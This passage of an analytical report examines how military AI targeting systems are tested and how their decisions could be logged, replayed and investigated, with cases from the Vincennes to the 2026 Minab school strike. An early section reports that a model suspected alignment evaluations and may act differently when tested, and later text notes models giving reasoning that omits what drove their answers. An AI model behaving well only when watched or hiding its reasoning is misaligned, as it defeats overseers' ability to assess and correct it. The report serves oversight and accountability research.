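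Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a general benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that don't exist. The models had to answer from memory, so these rates are a good argument against relying on a model's memory for facts about a building. Summarising documents supplied to the model is an easier task, and an analyst can check the model's statements against the reports.

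### Models that recognise tests

This testing assumes that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. With a classifier, this mostly depends on how closely the test images resemble real ones. A language model may also detect signs of a test, such as an invented place name or an unusually tidy dilemma, and respond differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise. The institute also finds that newer models increasingly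 solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers can't assume that a model will mention a test it has recognised.

The 96% does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour, and it comes from alignment tests, not tests of intelligence summaries. The model was also made by a company whose products the Pentagon has stopped using. Tests of a narrow task are probably less affected, since a model that can't find the decisive fact in a file won't find it just because the task looks like a test. The risk is greater for behaviour that a model can switch on and off, such as showing caution about civilians or contradicting an officer.

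Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using real files from past operations and mixing them into an office's daily work. They could also run a new model alongside the current system for a month, without showing its output to anyone who approves strikes, and have analysts check a random sample of that output. If the model omits decisive facts in 1% of test files but 4% of live ones, the test was too easy or too recognisable. A model might also mistake a real operation for an exercise and produce less careful work, which only checks on live work would reveal.

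### Whether bounded tasks are enough

Some researchers think that commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, should not be used in targeting systems. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that these models create new ways to attack military systems and the infrastructure connected to them, and that armies may need to insulate their AI from commercial models altogether. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the models the Pentagon bought in 2025 would probably not meet normal defence thresholds, and that independent assessment of vendors' claims had always been a core requirement for critical systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls capability evaluations and red teaming a "weak substitute" for established defence testing, which checks whether a system is fit for a particular purpose.

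Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways operators can't detect, and that commanders may defer to faulty plans. They would apply stricter oversight to any AI that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even when a person approves the attack.

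Officials answer mainly by pointing to that person. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reports. The technical case for testing comes more from evaluators such as O'Brien, who argues that a system can support a person well without reasoning like one. On this view, testers need to measure whether officers do a defined task better with a language model than without it, and don't need to settle what the model understands.

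O'Brien's approach addresses part of the criticism, because testing a model on one task with real users does test its fitness for purpose. It doesn't address the objection about new routes of attack, since no test can rule out every hidden instruction or every flaw in a vendor's training data. A purpose-built military model would give auditors better records of that data, but its answers would still vary and it could still follow instructions in documents. Testing bounded tasks also makes sense only if the software enforces the bounds, and Maven's tools for ad hoc analysis and custom assistants let users go well beyond any list of tested tasks.

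Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time and information to refuse. Reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours, at 20 minutes each, would take 42 officers working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20, the size of the one in the Army's exercises, would have under ten minutes per target on the same shifts, even if its members did nothing else. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, how long they took or how many they rejected.

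## What would it take to trace a weapon's decision?

An investigator could find out how long officers spent on each target in Iran only if somebody recorded this at the time. American policy has called for "traceable" AI since 2020 but doesn't require such a record. The official wording, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, calls only for an appropriate understanding of the technology, auditable methods and data sources, and design documentation.

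The official text of the Pentagon's "traceable" principle doesn't mention individual decisions, although the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) described it as covering decisions made by automated systems, a natural reading of the word. The proposal behind it, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), doesn't mention individual decisions either. The board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted "technical experts" to understand the department's AI. The department changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders and operators, but didn't define who is relevant.

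Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2022 that holding someone responsible for an outcome requires a clear record of the events that led to it. Probasco did not specify what that record should contain. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI still matter as a standard, although its projects don't always follow them closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

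The draft international rules have a similar gap. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, would require states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may break the law of war. It does not require them to keep a record of each engagement, so investigators might have little evidence. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and may have changed the wording by then.

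### Two trails that have to meet

The Defense Innovation Board distinguished traceability in development from traceability in deployment. In development, traceability links a requirement to the data, then to a model version and its test results. In deployment, it links the sensor's input to the software's output, then to what a person did and what the weapon hit.

Engineers can keep a record of a system's development in a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the evidence for it. The Pentagon's responsible AI (RAI) toolkit includes a checklist, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, that asks teams whether they plan to keep such a matrix for model versions and test results. It also asks whether they will document who collected and labelled the data and how it was later modified.

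Suppose a drone's detector must mislabel fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank. One row of the traceability matrix would link this requirement to training dataset 7, detector version 4.2 and a test in which the detector made no errors on 2,995 civilian vehicles. If the next row, for version 4.3, has no test result, nobody has shown that the newer version meets the requirement.

For the operational trail, the Board suggested logging who may use a system, who did use it and for what purpose. For systems that keep learning from live data, where nobody can trace every input, it suggested probing them automatically with hypothetical cases and keeping the results. For example, a unit might run the same 500 images through a detector every morning. If the detector labels 480 correctly on Monday and 455 on Thursday, investigators can tell that something changed and roughly when.

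The model version links the log of a strike to the records of how the model was trained and tested. If the log doesn't include it, investigators may know that the drone labelled a tractor as a tank but not which training data or tests to examine.

### A minimum decision record

Manual 5000.101 doesn't require a log of each engagement, so it doesn't list the fields a log should contain. Gubrud and Altmann, physicists who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, made an early and fairly detailed proposal in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They suggested storing the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.

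Their aim was to prove that a person had ordered the attack. Finding the cause of a mistake also requires a record of the software's version, scores and settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that logs for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, also include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced each decision.

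The record below combines these ideas for a fictional engagement. A semi-autonomous drone searches farmland for tanks, its operator approves a target, and the drone hits a tractor under a tarpaulin.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Image taken at 09:14:07.2; clock set at 08:51 and accurate to 0.1 seconds |
| Sensor data | 30 seconds of original images, with their hash; camera normal; two position sources agree within 12 metres |
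| Software | Detector 4.2, tracker 2.0, configuration 17; all hashes match the approved files, except the configuration |
| Scores | Tank 0.74, tractor 0.21; highest tank score over the next 20 seconds, 0.77 |
| Threshold | 0.70; changed from 0.80 the previous evening through a shared maintenance account |
| Rejected alternatives | "Tractor" for the same object; a second object with a tank score of 0.58 |
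| Operator's display | Small image with the label "tank" and no score; visible for 4.1 seconds |
| Approval | Operator 23, at 09:14:11.7, without enlarging the image |
| Rule applied | Attack tanks only, inside area B, until noon |
| Outcome | Approach began at 09:14:12 and impact came at 09:14:31; later images show a burnt tractor |

The clocks have to be accurate enough to put events in order. If the tablet and the drone disagreed by two seconds, the drone might seem to have begun its approach before the operator approved. Drones often set their clocks by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. Losing the signal need not be a serious problem on a short flight, because an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only 0.036 seconds in half an hour.

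Investigators can use a hash to check that nobody has altered a stored image, but they can't recover a lost image from it. If they have only the hash, they can't see whether the tractor looked like a tank.

The record should have a separate field for the rule because units may change it from day to day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes converting the rules of engagement and the mission plan into instructions that software can check. The software would then block an attack outside the rules or refer it to a named commander. The record could include the result of each check. The attack in the invented engagement would have passed the check because the software had labelled the tractor as a tank.

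### Four possible causes

With this record, an investigator can test each explanation for the strike. A sensor error is unlikely, because the images are sharp, the camera was working and the two position sources agree. If the images had been badly blurred, or the position had been 600 metres off, the investigator would start with the sensors.

The model wrongly gave a tractor a much higher score as a tank than as a tractor. But testers had approved the system with a threshold of 0.80, and the tank score never rose above 0.77, so the tractor would not have appeared as a target at the approved setting. The change of threshold is therefore the most direct technical cause. If the tank score had been 0.93, the tractor would have appeared at either setting, and the investigator would look mainly at the model and its training data.

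The operator approved a wrong target, but another operator might have done the same. Investigators could test this by showing the same 4.1-second display, mixed in with ordinary cases, to 20 other operators. If 17 of them approve the target, fixing the display and the procedure is more urgent than retraining the operator. If only one did, or if the original display had shown an obvious tractor for a full minute, operator error would be the better explanation.

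The record also leaves responsibility unclear, because several people could have changed the threshold through the shared account. Australian defence policy, as *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it, addresses part of this problem by requiring an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function. Staff must also document every delegation of authority and every transfer of accountability between officers. These requirements would at least identify who was answerable for the drone's setting, even if it remained unclear who had typed it in.

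What the operator saw matters as much as the approval. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that human oversight can exist on paper while opaque software and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer) undermine it. Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A log that contained only "approved" would not show whether the operator had thought for four seconds or 20 minutes.

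One remedy is to make people respond to each report. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a surveillance system in which users have to click on every report and update to acknowledge it, and the system logs the clicks. The paper treats this as a way to ensure informed decisions, but a click shows only that somebody clicked. Someone who receives 300 reports in a shift may well start clicking without reading.

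Units should also keep records of targets that operators refused. If a unit stores data only when a weapon fires, nobody can tell whether the operator usually refuses half the suggestions or none of them, or whether 4.1 seconds was unusually short.

### Making the record hard to alter

After a mistaken strike, the people with access to the record may have a reason to change it. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. Let r<sub>n</sub> be the nth record, h<sub>n</sub> its entry in the chain and H the hash function:

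h<sub>n</sub> = H(r<sub>n</sub>, h<sub>n−1</sub>)

Each entry depends on the one before. If someone changes the threshold in record 40 from 0.70 to 0.80, entry 40 and all later entries no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every entry from 40 onwards. To prevent this, the unit has to regularly send the latest entry to somebody outside its control.

A digital signature adds evidence of where a record came from. The console signs each record with a secret key, ideally held in a chip that never releases it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if operators share a login, the signature identifies only the console.

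Gubrud and Altmann designed an international version. A state would keep its own engagement records, and a "glass box", with hardware and software open to inspection, would store a hash of each record with the time of the attack command. A treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. A second glass box on the weapon would detect when the weapon fires. Comparing the times from the two boxes would reveal whether the weapon had fired without an earlier command from the console.

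*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes that the treaty organisation ask for some of the original records later, perhaps after several months, when they no longer matter to the fighting. It could choose engagements at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person. The state would reveal nothing until then, since nobody can work out a record's contents from its hash. An inspector general within one country could hold the hashes in the same way, without a treaty.

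Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. This is an advocate's estimate for a system that still needs development and testing. Altmann also acknowledges that researchers have to study ways of cheating.

Even a perfect seal proves only that a record hasn't changed since someone sealed it. If an enemy spoofed the drone's position, the chain would preserve the wrong position. Numbering the records helps investigators notice missing ones, but it doesn't reveal events that happened while the recorder was switched off.

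### Running the decision again

In a replay, engineers feed the stored input into the same version of the software. They can then change one thing at a time. For the tractor, they might restore the threshold to 0.80, digitally remove the tarpaulin, or substitute detector 4.3. These tests give stronger evidence of a cause than the original output alone, because engineers can see what happens without the suspected cause.

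A replay of a weapon's decision may give a different answer from the original. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. If a processor that keeps four significant digits adds 4 to 10,000, it rounds the sum back to 10,000, and subtracting 10,000 leaves zero. If it subtracts first and then adds 4, the result is 4. Real processors keep more digits, but they split a neural network's sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter if the threshold is 0.8 and a score of 0.8000001 becomes 0.7999999.

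Other differences can be larger:

- The drone may have skipped frames because its processor was too hot, while the laboratory computer processes all of them.
- A tracker's answer depends on earlier frames, so a replay from the moment of approval starts with the wrong history.
- If the drone stored compressed video, engineers don't have the exact pixels that the detector received.
- A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and its vendor may have withdrawn the version that a unit used.

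Engineers can reduce these problems by storing the original output, the random settings and the tracker's internal state alongside the input. They should also run the replay many times. If 97 of 100 runs label the tractor as a tank, the model is the likely source of the label. If only three do, the original result may have depended on timing or rounding, and investigators should also check the hardware.

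Engineers cannot rerun the operator's decision, because the operator now knows how the attack ended. This is another reason to store what the display showed, so that people who don't know the outcome can view it.

### Instruments inside the software

A system's input and output may not show which part of it failed. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems therefore recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means building logging tools into the software. During tests and operations, these tools record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings, and the steps by which it chose an action. According to the guidebook, engineers can use this data to tell whether a failure came from a coding error, an inadequate algorithm, insufficient training data or faulty hardware.

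In the red team's barn exercise, a video from the ground would show a drone flying into a tractor, which would look like the detector's mistake. An internal log would point to the tracker and the missing label check, so the engineers would not spend a month collecting more pictures of tractors to fix the detector.

The guidebook warns that these instruments make a system more complex, can be expensive to build, and may produce an overwhelming amount of data. Suppose a detector calculates 10 million internal values per image, each taking two bytes, and processes 30 images a second. Storing every value would take 600 megabytes a second, or more than a terabyte in half an hour, so engineers have to choose what to keep before they know what will go wrong.

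Even a complete set of internal values might not make sense to anyone. The guidebook acknowledges that explainable AI tools, which try to show why a model gave an answer, may still be needed. It reports finding few resources for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI. Its advice isn't binding and excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only recommends targets.

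### Why an explanation may be wrong

One question for teams on the Pentagon's checklist is whether the system automatically includes an explanation in its output. Such an explanation may help an operator, but an investigator shouldn't treat it as a record of what happened inside the model.

The surveillance system in the reconnaissance paper highlights movements near a camp and lists the number, speed and direction of objects as the features that contributed most to its threat assessment. Such an explanation can be exact if a simple formula combines those features, but a short explanation of a neural network with millions of parameters generally omits most of the calculation.

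Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, are a common example. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making them and found that some produced much the same picture even after the researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects. An investigator who saw a tank's gun highlighted in red could easily take this as evidence that the model had recognised the gun.

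Engineers can check a heat map by replaying the decision with parts of the image covered. Suppose the heat map for the tractor highlights a pole that looks like a gun. When engineers cover the pole, the tank score falls only from 0.74 to 0.72. When they cover the edge of the tarpaulin instead, it falls to 0.31, so the tarpaulin evidently mattered more than the pole. This test isn't perfect either, because putting a grey patch over any part of an image may itself change the score.

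A language model's explanation is easier to read but no more reliable. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models often followed the pattern and wrongly chose "A", but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, a model might rank a building highly because it comes first in a file, but give the building's location as the reason. Investigators could test this by reordering the file and rerunning the request.

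A decision record should include any explanation the software showed the operator, since it may have influenced the approval. But the record should label the explanation as something the software displayed and keep it separate from the measured inputs, scores and settings.

### What an expendable drone can send home

Suppose a small attack drone flies for 30 minutes with two cameras, each producing video at 5 megabits per second. The cameras generate 2.25 gigabytes in total. A cheap memory card can hold this, but the drone destroys the card when it hits its target. If the drone can use 100 kilobits per second of its radio link for records, it can send 22.5 megabytes during the flight, which is 1% of the size of the video.

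| Data | Size | Time to send at 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One hash | 32 bytes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Text fields of one decision record | 2 kilobytes | 0.16 seconds |
| Cropped image of the target | 20 kilobytes | 1.6 seconds |
| Full still image | 200 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| Ten seconds of video from one camera | 6.25 megabytes | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| All the video | 2.25 gigabytes | 50 hours |

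The approach in the invented engagement lasted 19 seconds, long enough for the drone to send the text fields and 11 cropped images. These would probably show whether it was still following the vehicle the operator had chosen. The drone could send the text and one cropped image before the approach, then new crops until impact. The tablet can also record the video the operator received. That video is the best evidence of what the operator saw, but it may be too heavily compressed to replay the detector's decision.

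Jamming can disrupt this plan. In the red team's attack, the link was down when the tracker switched from the tank to the tractor, so the last images would never have arrived. Altmann proposes that a weapon that destroys itself should send its information to the control station before it attacks. This would preserve a record of the operator's approval but miss anything that went wrong afterwards. The designers could make the drone turn back whenever it can't send its record, but jamming would then stop the attack. A second drone could film the attack from a distance, but this would require another aircraft and crew, and the video wouldn't include the first drone's scores.

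If a drone crashes without exploding, the enemy may recover its memory card. Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that investigators can obtain flight logs, images and video from downed drones. The hardware also provides clues. For instance, a drone that apparently couldn't receive remote commands probably operated autonomously. But military drones may have self-destruct functions and strong encryption, which stop neutral investigators as well as the enemy.

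A drone can encrypt its records so that its owners can still read them but captors can't. The drone carries a public key that can only encrypt, and the key that decrypts stays at headquarters, so even the drone can't read what is on its own memory card. This protection matters because an enemy could use the stored images and their scores to train a copy of the detector, and could use the threshold to work out how much camouflage is enough. That risk also gives an armed force a reason, or an excuse, to refuse access to outsiders.

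### The comparison with flight recorders

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests that automated systems could carry tools like aviation's "black boxes". An airliner's data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight data and must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. This protection makes it weigh several kilograms, more than many small attack drones can carry.

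An airliner's flight recorder also has less data to store and is usually easier to recover. A common format stores up to 1,024 values a second at 12 bits each, so 25 hours of data take up about 138 megabytes, a sixteenth of the drone's half-hour of video. Airliners generally don't record video of what the pilots saw, but the operator's view is among the most important fields in a weapon's decision record. Investigators can usually search for an airliner's wreckage with the help of the country where it came down, whereas a drone's wreckage often lies behind enemy lines.

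The comparison works better for large drones that return to base, and for decision-support systems, whose servers are far from the explosion. If a unit stored 20 megabytes of documents, images and settings for each of 1,000 targets, the archive would take up 20 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick. The difficulty with these systems is joining the records. One company's software may find a building in an image, another's language model may summarise the reports on it, and a third system may send the order to an aircraft two days later. In deployments with several agents, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the logs coherent. For a strike, this would mean giving the target one identification number at the start and requiring every supplier to keep it in their logs.

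## What have investigators been able to reconstruct after mistaken attacks?

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Its Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft by radar and guided the ship's missiles, had stored its data on tape. The tapes were close to a decision record, and they contradicted what the crew remembered.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Several said it had been descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

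Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. According to the tapes, the aircraft had climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. Data from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, matched the tapes, so the investigators could reject the account of several witnesses who were probably sincere.

The tapes also helped explain a crew member's report of a military identification code. The airliner's recorded replies included no such code. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left the system's query aimed at Bandar Abbas after the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered it.

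Investigators couldn't tell from the radar data why trained officers mistook a climb for a descent. Fogarty blamed stress and the expectation of an attack. A later theory is that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard that aircraft's altitude instead. Both are plausible, and both could be true.

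The United States published a censored version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks but did not acknowledge for years that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. It punished nobody, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Both times, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile.

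Britain's accident board reconstructed the first case in some detail. The Tornado's flight path fitted the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board attributed the misclassification to the criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide when they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. It also found that the crew had not been trained to recognise false alarms.

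The silent transponder was harder to explain. It had passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The board thought a fault was the most likely reason.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the second case, a shootdown, in *Army of None* (2018). An officer who believed a missile was coming ordered the launchers made ready. They were in automatic mode, so they fired. Even an accurate log could mislead investigators if it contained only the order and the launch, because it would look the same whether the officer had decided to shoot or had only meant to prepare.

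The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic, that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. An investigator who looked only at the battery's data would learn that the crew had a minute to decide, but not that the Army had had years to fix the problem.

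### Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people rests on a few lines in a United Nations report. In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had pursued retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar during fighting near Tripoli a year earlier. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

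The report doesn't say whether any Kargu-2 was in that mode during the attack, or whether one killed anybody. It says the drones "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests that people were controlling at least some of them. STM, the manufacturer, said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

The panel had to establish who had sent weapons to Libya, and identifying the drone's model was enough for that. To determine whether a drone chose its own target, investigators would need its control mode, its software settings and the operator's commands, and no side has published any of these. It also isn't certain that the attack was a mistake, because Haftar's fighters may have been the intended targets whether a person or the drone selected them.

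### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The death toll is unsettled. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the UN figure of at least 156. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

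President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. But by 5 March an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a formal investigation had followed. Egypt Independent reports that the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command but has not named the general.

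The most detailed account of what went wrong is second-hand. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators summarised press reports about the investigation in July. According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. The New Arab, citing three sources who spoke to CNN, adds that the software for developing targets carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which people ignored for "expediency".

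Outsiders could see part of this for themselves. The Washington Post (2026) and the experts it consulted dated the changes from satellite images.

| When | Evidence that the building was a school | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Builders add separate entrances | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible | Google Earth |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the apparent change of use | A tool not connected to the targeting database |
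| Before the strike | Alerts warn that target intelligence is old (no specific evidence of a school) | The target-development software |

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos, photographs, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. According to YAC News, they found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike.

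The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile was not one that had missed the base, though the Americans may not have known the building was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" because it had failed to verify the target properly. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which isn't legally binding.

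The physical evidence is strong on whose missile it was and where it was aimed. It is much weaker on what happened inside the American targeting process, because none of the evidence the mission reportedly used came from American targeting records. The public depends on unnamed officials for accounts of that process, and those accounts mostly agree. In May, the news service Bloomberg Government reported that the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that defense secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the report closed until after the 3 November elections.

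The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by early December, and doesn't appear to have published the target file, the approval log or the alerts. The public therefore doesn't know who nominated the building, who approved the strike, what those people saw, or who dismissed the warnings.

### Whether AI played a part at Minab

AI's role in the strike is unsettled. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that officials thought ordinary human error was more likely. The reported failures fit that view, since people can err by relying on an outdated database entry without any AI. The alerts don't prove that AI was involved, because a simple date check could produce them.

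Klare reports that critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign. Maven, which also included a language model at the time, could match targets with the units best placed to strike them and propose munitions. If the school was already in the database as a naval building, such software could have sped up an attack on it without having selected it as a target. The speed might also have left officers less time to check. Nobody has published evidence that either happened at Minab.

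The Washington hearing of 16 September doesn't establish how this building became a target. As Oliverio reports it, the witnesses' warning about human approval concerned AI-enabled decisions in general.

The Pentagon could answer much of the question with two kinds of records from its own systems, one showing which person or program added the building to the list and the other showing every change to its priority. If an officer added it in 2012 and no software ever changed its rank, AI played at most a small part. If a program raised it from 900th to 90th on the first morning, investigators would want to know why.

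### What the law needs from a record

Courts judge a commander on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to advance there. A useful record therefore has to preserve what the commander saw, including the date of each image, because an investigator can't reconstruct that from the current version of the database alone.

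Investigators also ask which precautions the attackers took. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A Patriot crew with a minute to act could do little, but in the Minab case the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

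To test that argument, investigators need to know which checks people could have made but didn't, and ordinary logs often omit this. For example, they need to know whether a recent image was available and how long it would have taken to open. Recording the date of the last verification and the sources the reviewer consulted would help.

The third issue is whether the error was foreseeable. The Pentagon's former adviser on precision warfare, Wes Bryant, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of fundamental targeting standards. If reports about the alerts and the 2019 note are accurate, the system had warned of old data and an analyst had spotted this particular error, which would support his view.

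But a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or consciously ignored, and knowledge spread across an organisation doesn't automatically prove that. The analyst who knew about the school may not have known about the planned strike, and the officer who approved the strike may not have seen the note. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, normally requires intent and knowledge, so even proven recklessness might not be enough there. A state can be responsible for breaking the law even if no one identifies a guilty individual, and the mission's finding about "the US" is closer to that kind of responsibility.

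### Do better logs close the responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns may do something that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be wrong if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

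Logs can supply missing evidence. If someone lowered a detection threshold without permission, investigators can identify that person from a good log and treat the case as ordinary misconduct. But if everyone acted reasonably and the model failed in a way nobody could have expected, a perfect log will let investigators confirm this, though it won't resolve Matthias's responsibility gap.

A log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person who takes the blame for a complex system's failure its "moral crumple zone". The operator's approval is logged with a name and a time, but a decision to cut the number of reviewers may have been made in a meeting months earlier. At Minab, a log might contain the line "alert dismissed" next to one officer's name. That would look like a personal lapse if only one target in 1,000 had an alert.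 But if 400 had one and a superior had told staff to clear them all by morning, most of the blame would belong higher up.

This is a good reason to log more than the last click. The record could include the instructions about alerts, the number of targets assigned to each reviewer and who approved the schedule. Without any record, the last operator can still become the scapegoat and has less evidence to offer in defence. With a full log, the operator could show that a superior ordered the alerts to be cleared.

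The second objection is harder to answer, because the state that keeps the log usually decides who sees it. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. The senators say investigators submitted their report in April. More detailed logs might have made that report more accurate, but neither the logs nor hashes held by an outside body would have forced anyone to publish it.

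States have real secrets to protect, such as intelligence sources and the weaknesses of a weapon, but that doesn't justify withholding everything. The senators asked for an unclassified version as well as the complete one, and the United States published a censored report on the Vincennes within weeks. Victims learn very little from a log that stays secret, though it may still help the army that keeps it avoid another mistake.

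### Repeated assessment after accidents

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Kwik (2025) argues that armies should do everything feasible to prevent a failure from recurring once they can know about it. Kwik accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable.

In Kwik's first hypothetical case, autonomous drones kill civilians because a pattern in traditional local clothing confuses the model when seen from a particular angle. Testers had checked ordinary regional dress but missed this pattern. In the second, officers under pressure write urgent requests to a language model that helps analyse targets. The model responds by favouring speed over accuracy, and many of the targets they approve with its help are civilians. Kwik treats both as genuine accidents because the people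 involved had tested the systems and had no reason to expect the failure.

The proposal has two parts. In iterative review, the authority that cleared the system reconsiders its legal and technical assessment as evidence arrives from the field. In iterative assessment during deployment, the units that use the system report failures, learn from other units' reports and change how they use it. After the first drone accident, for example, commanders could keep the drones out of areas where people wear the pattern until engineers fix the model.

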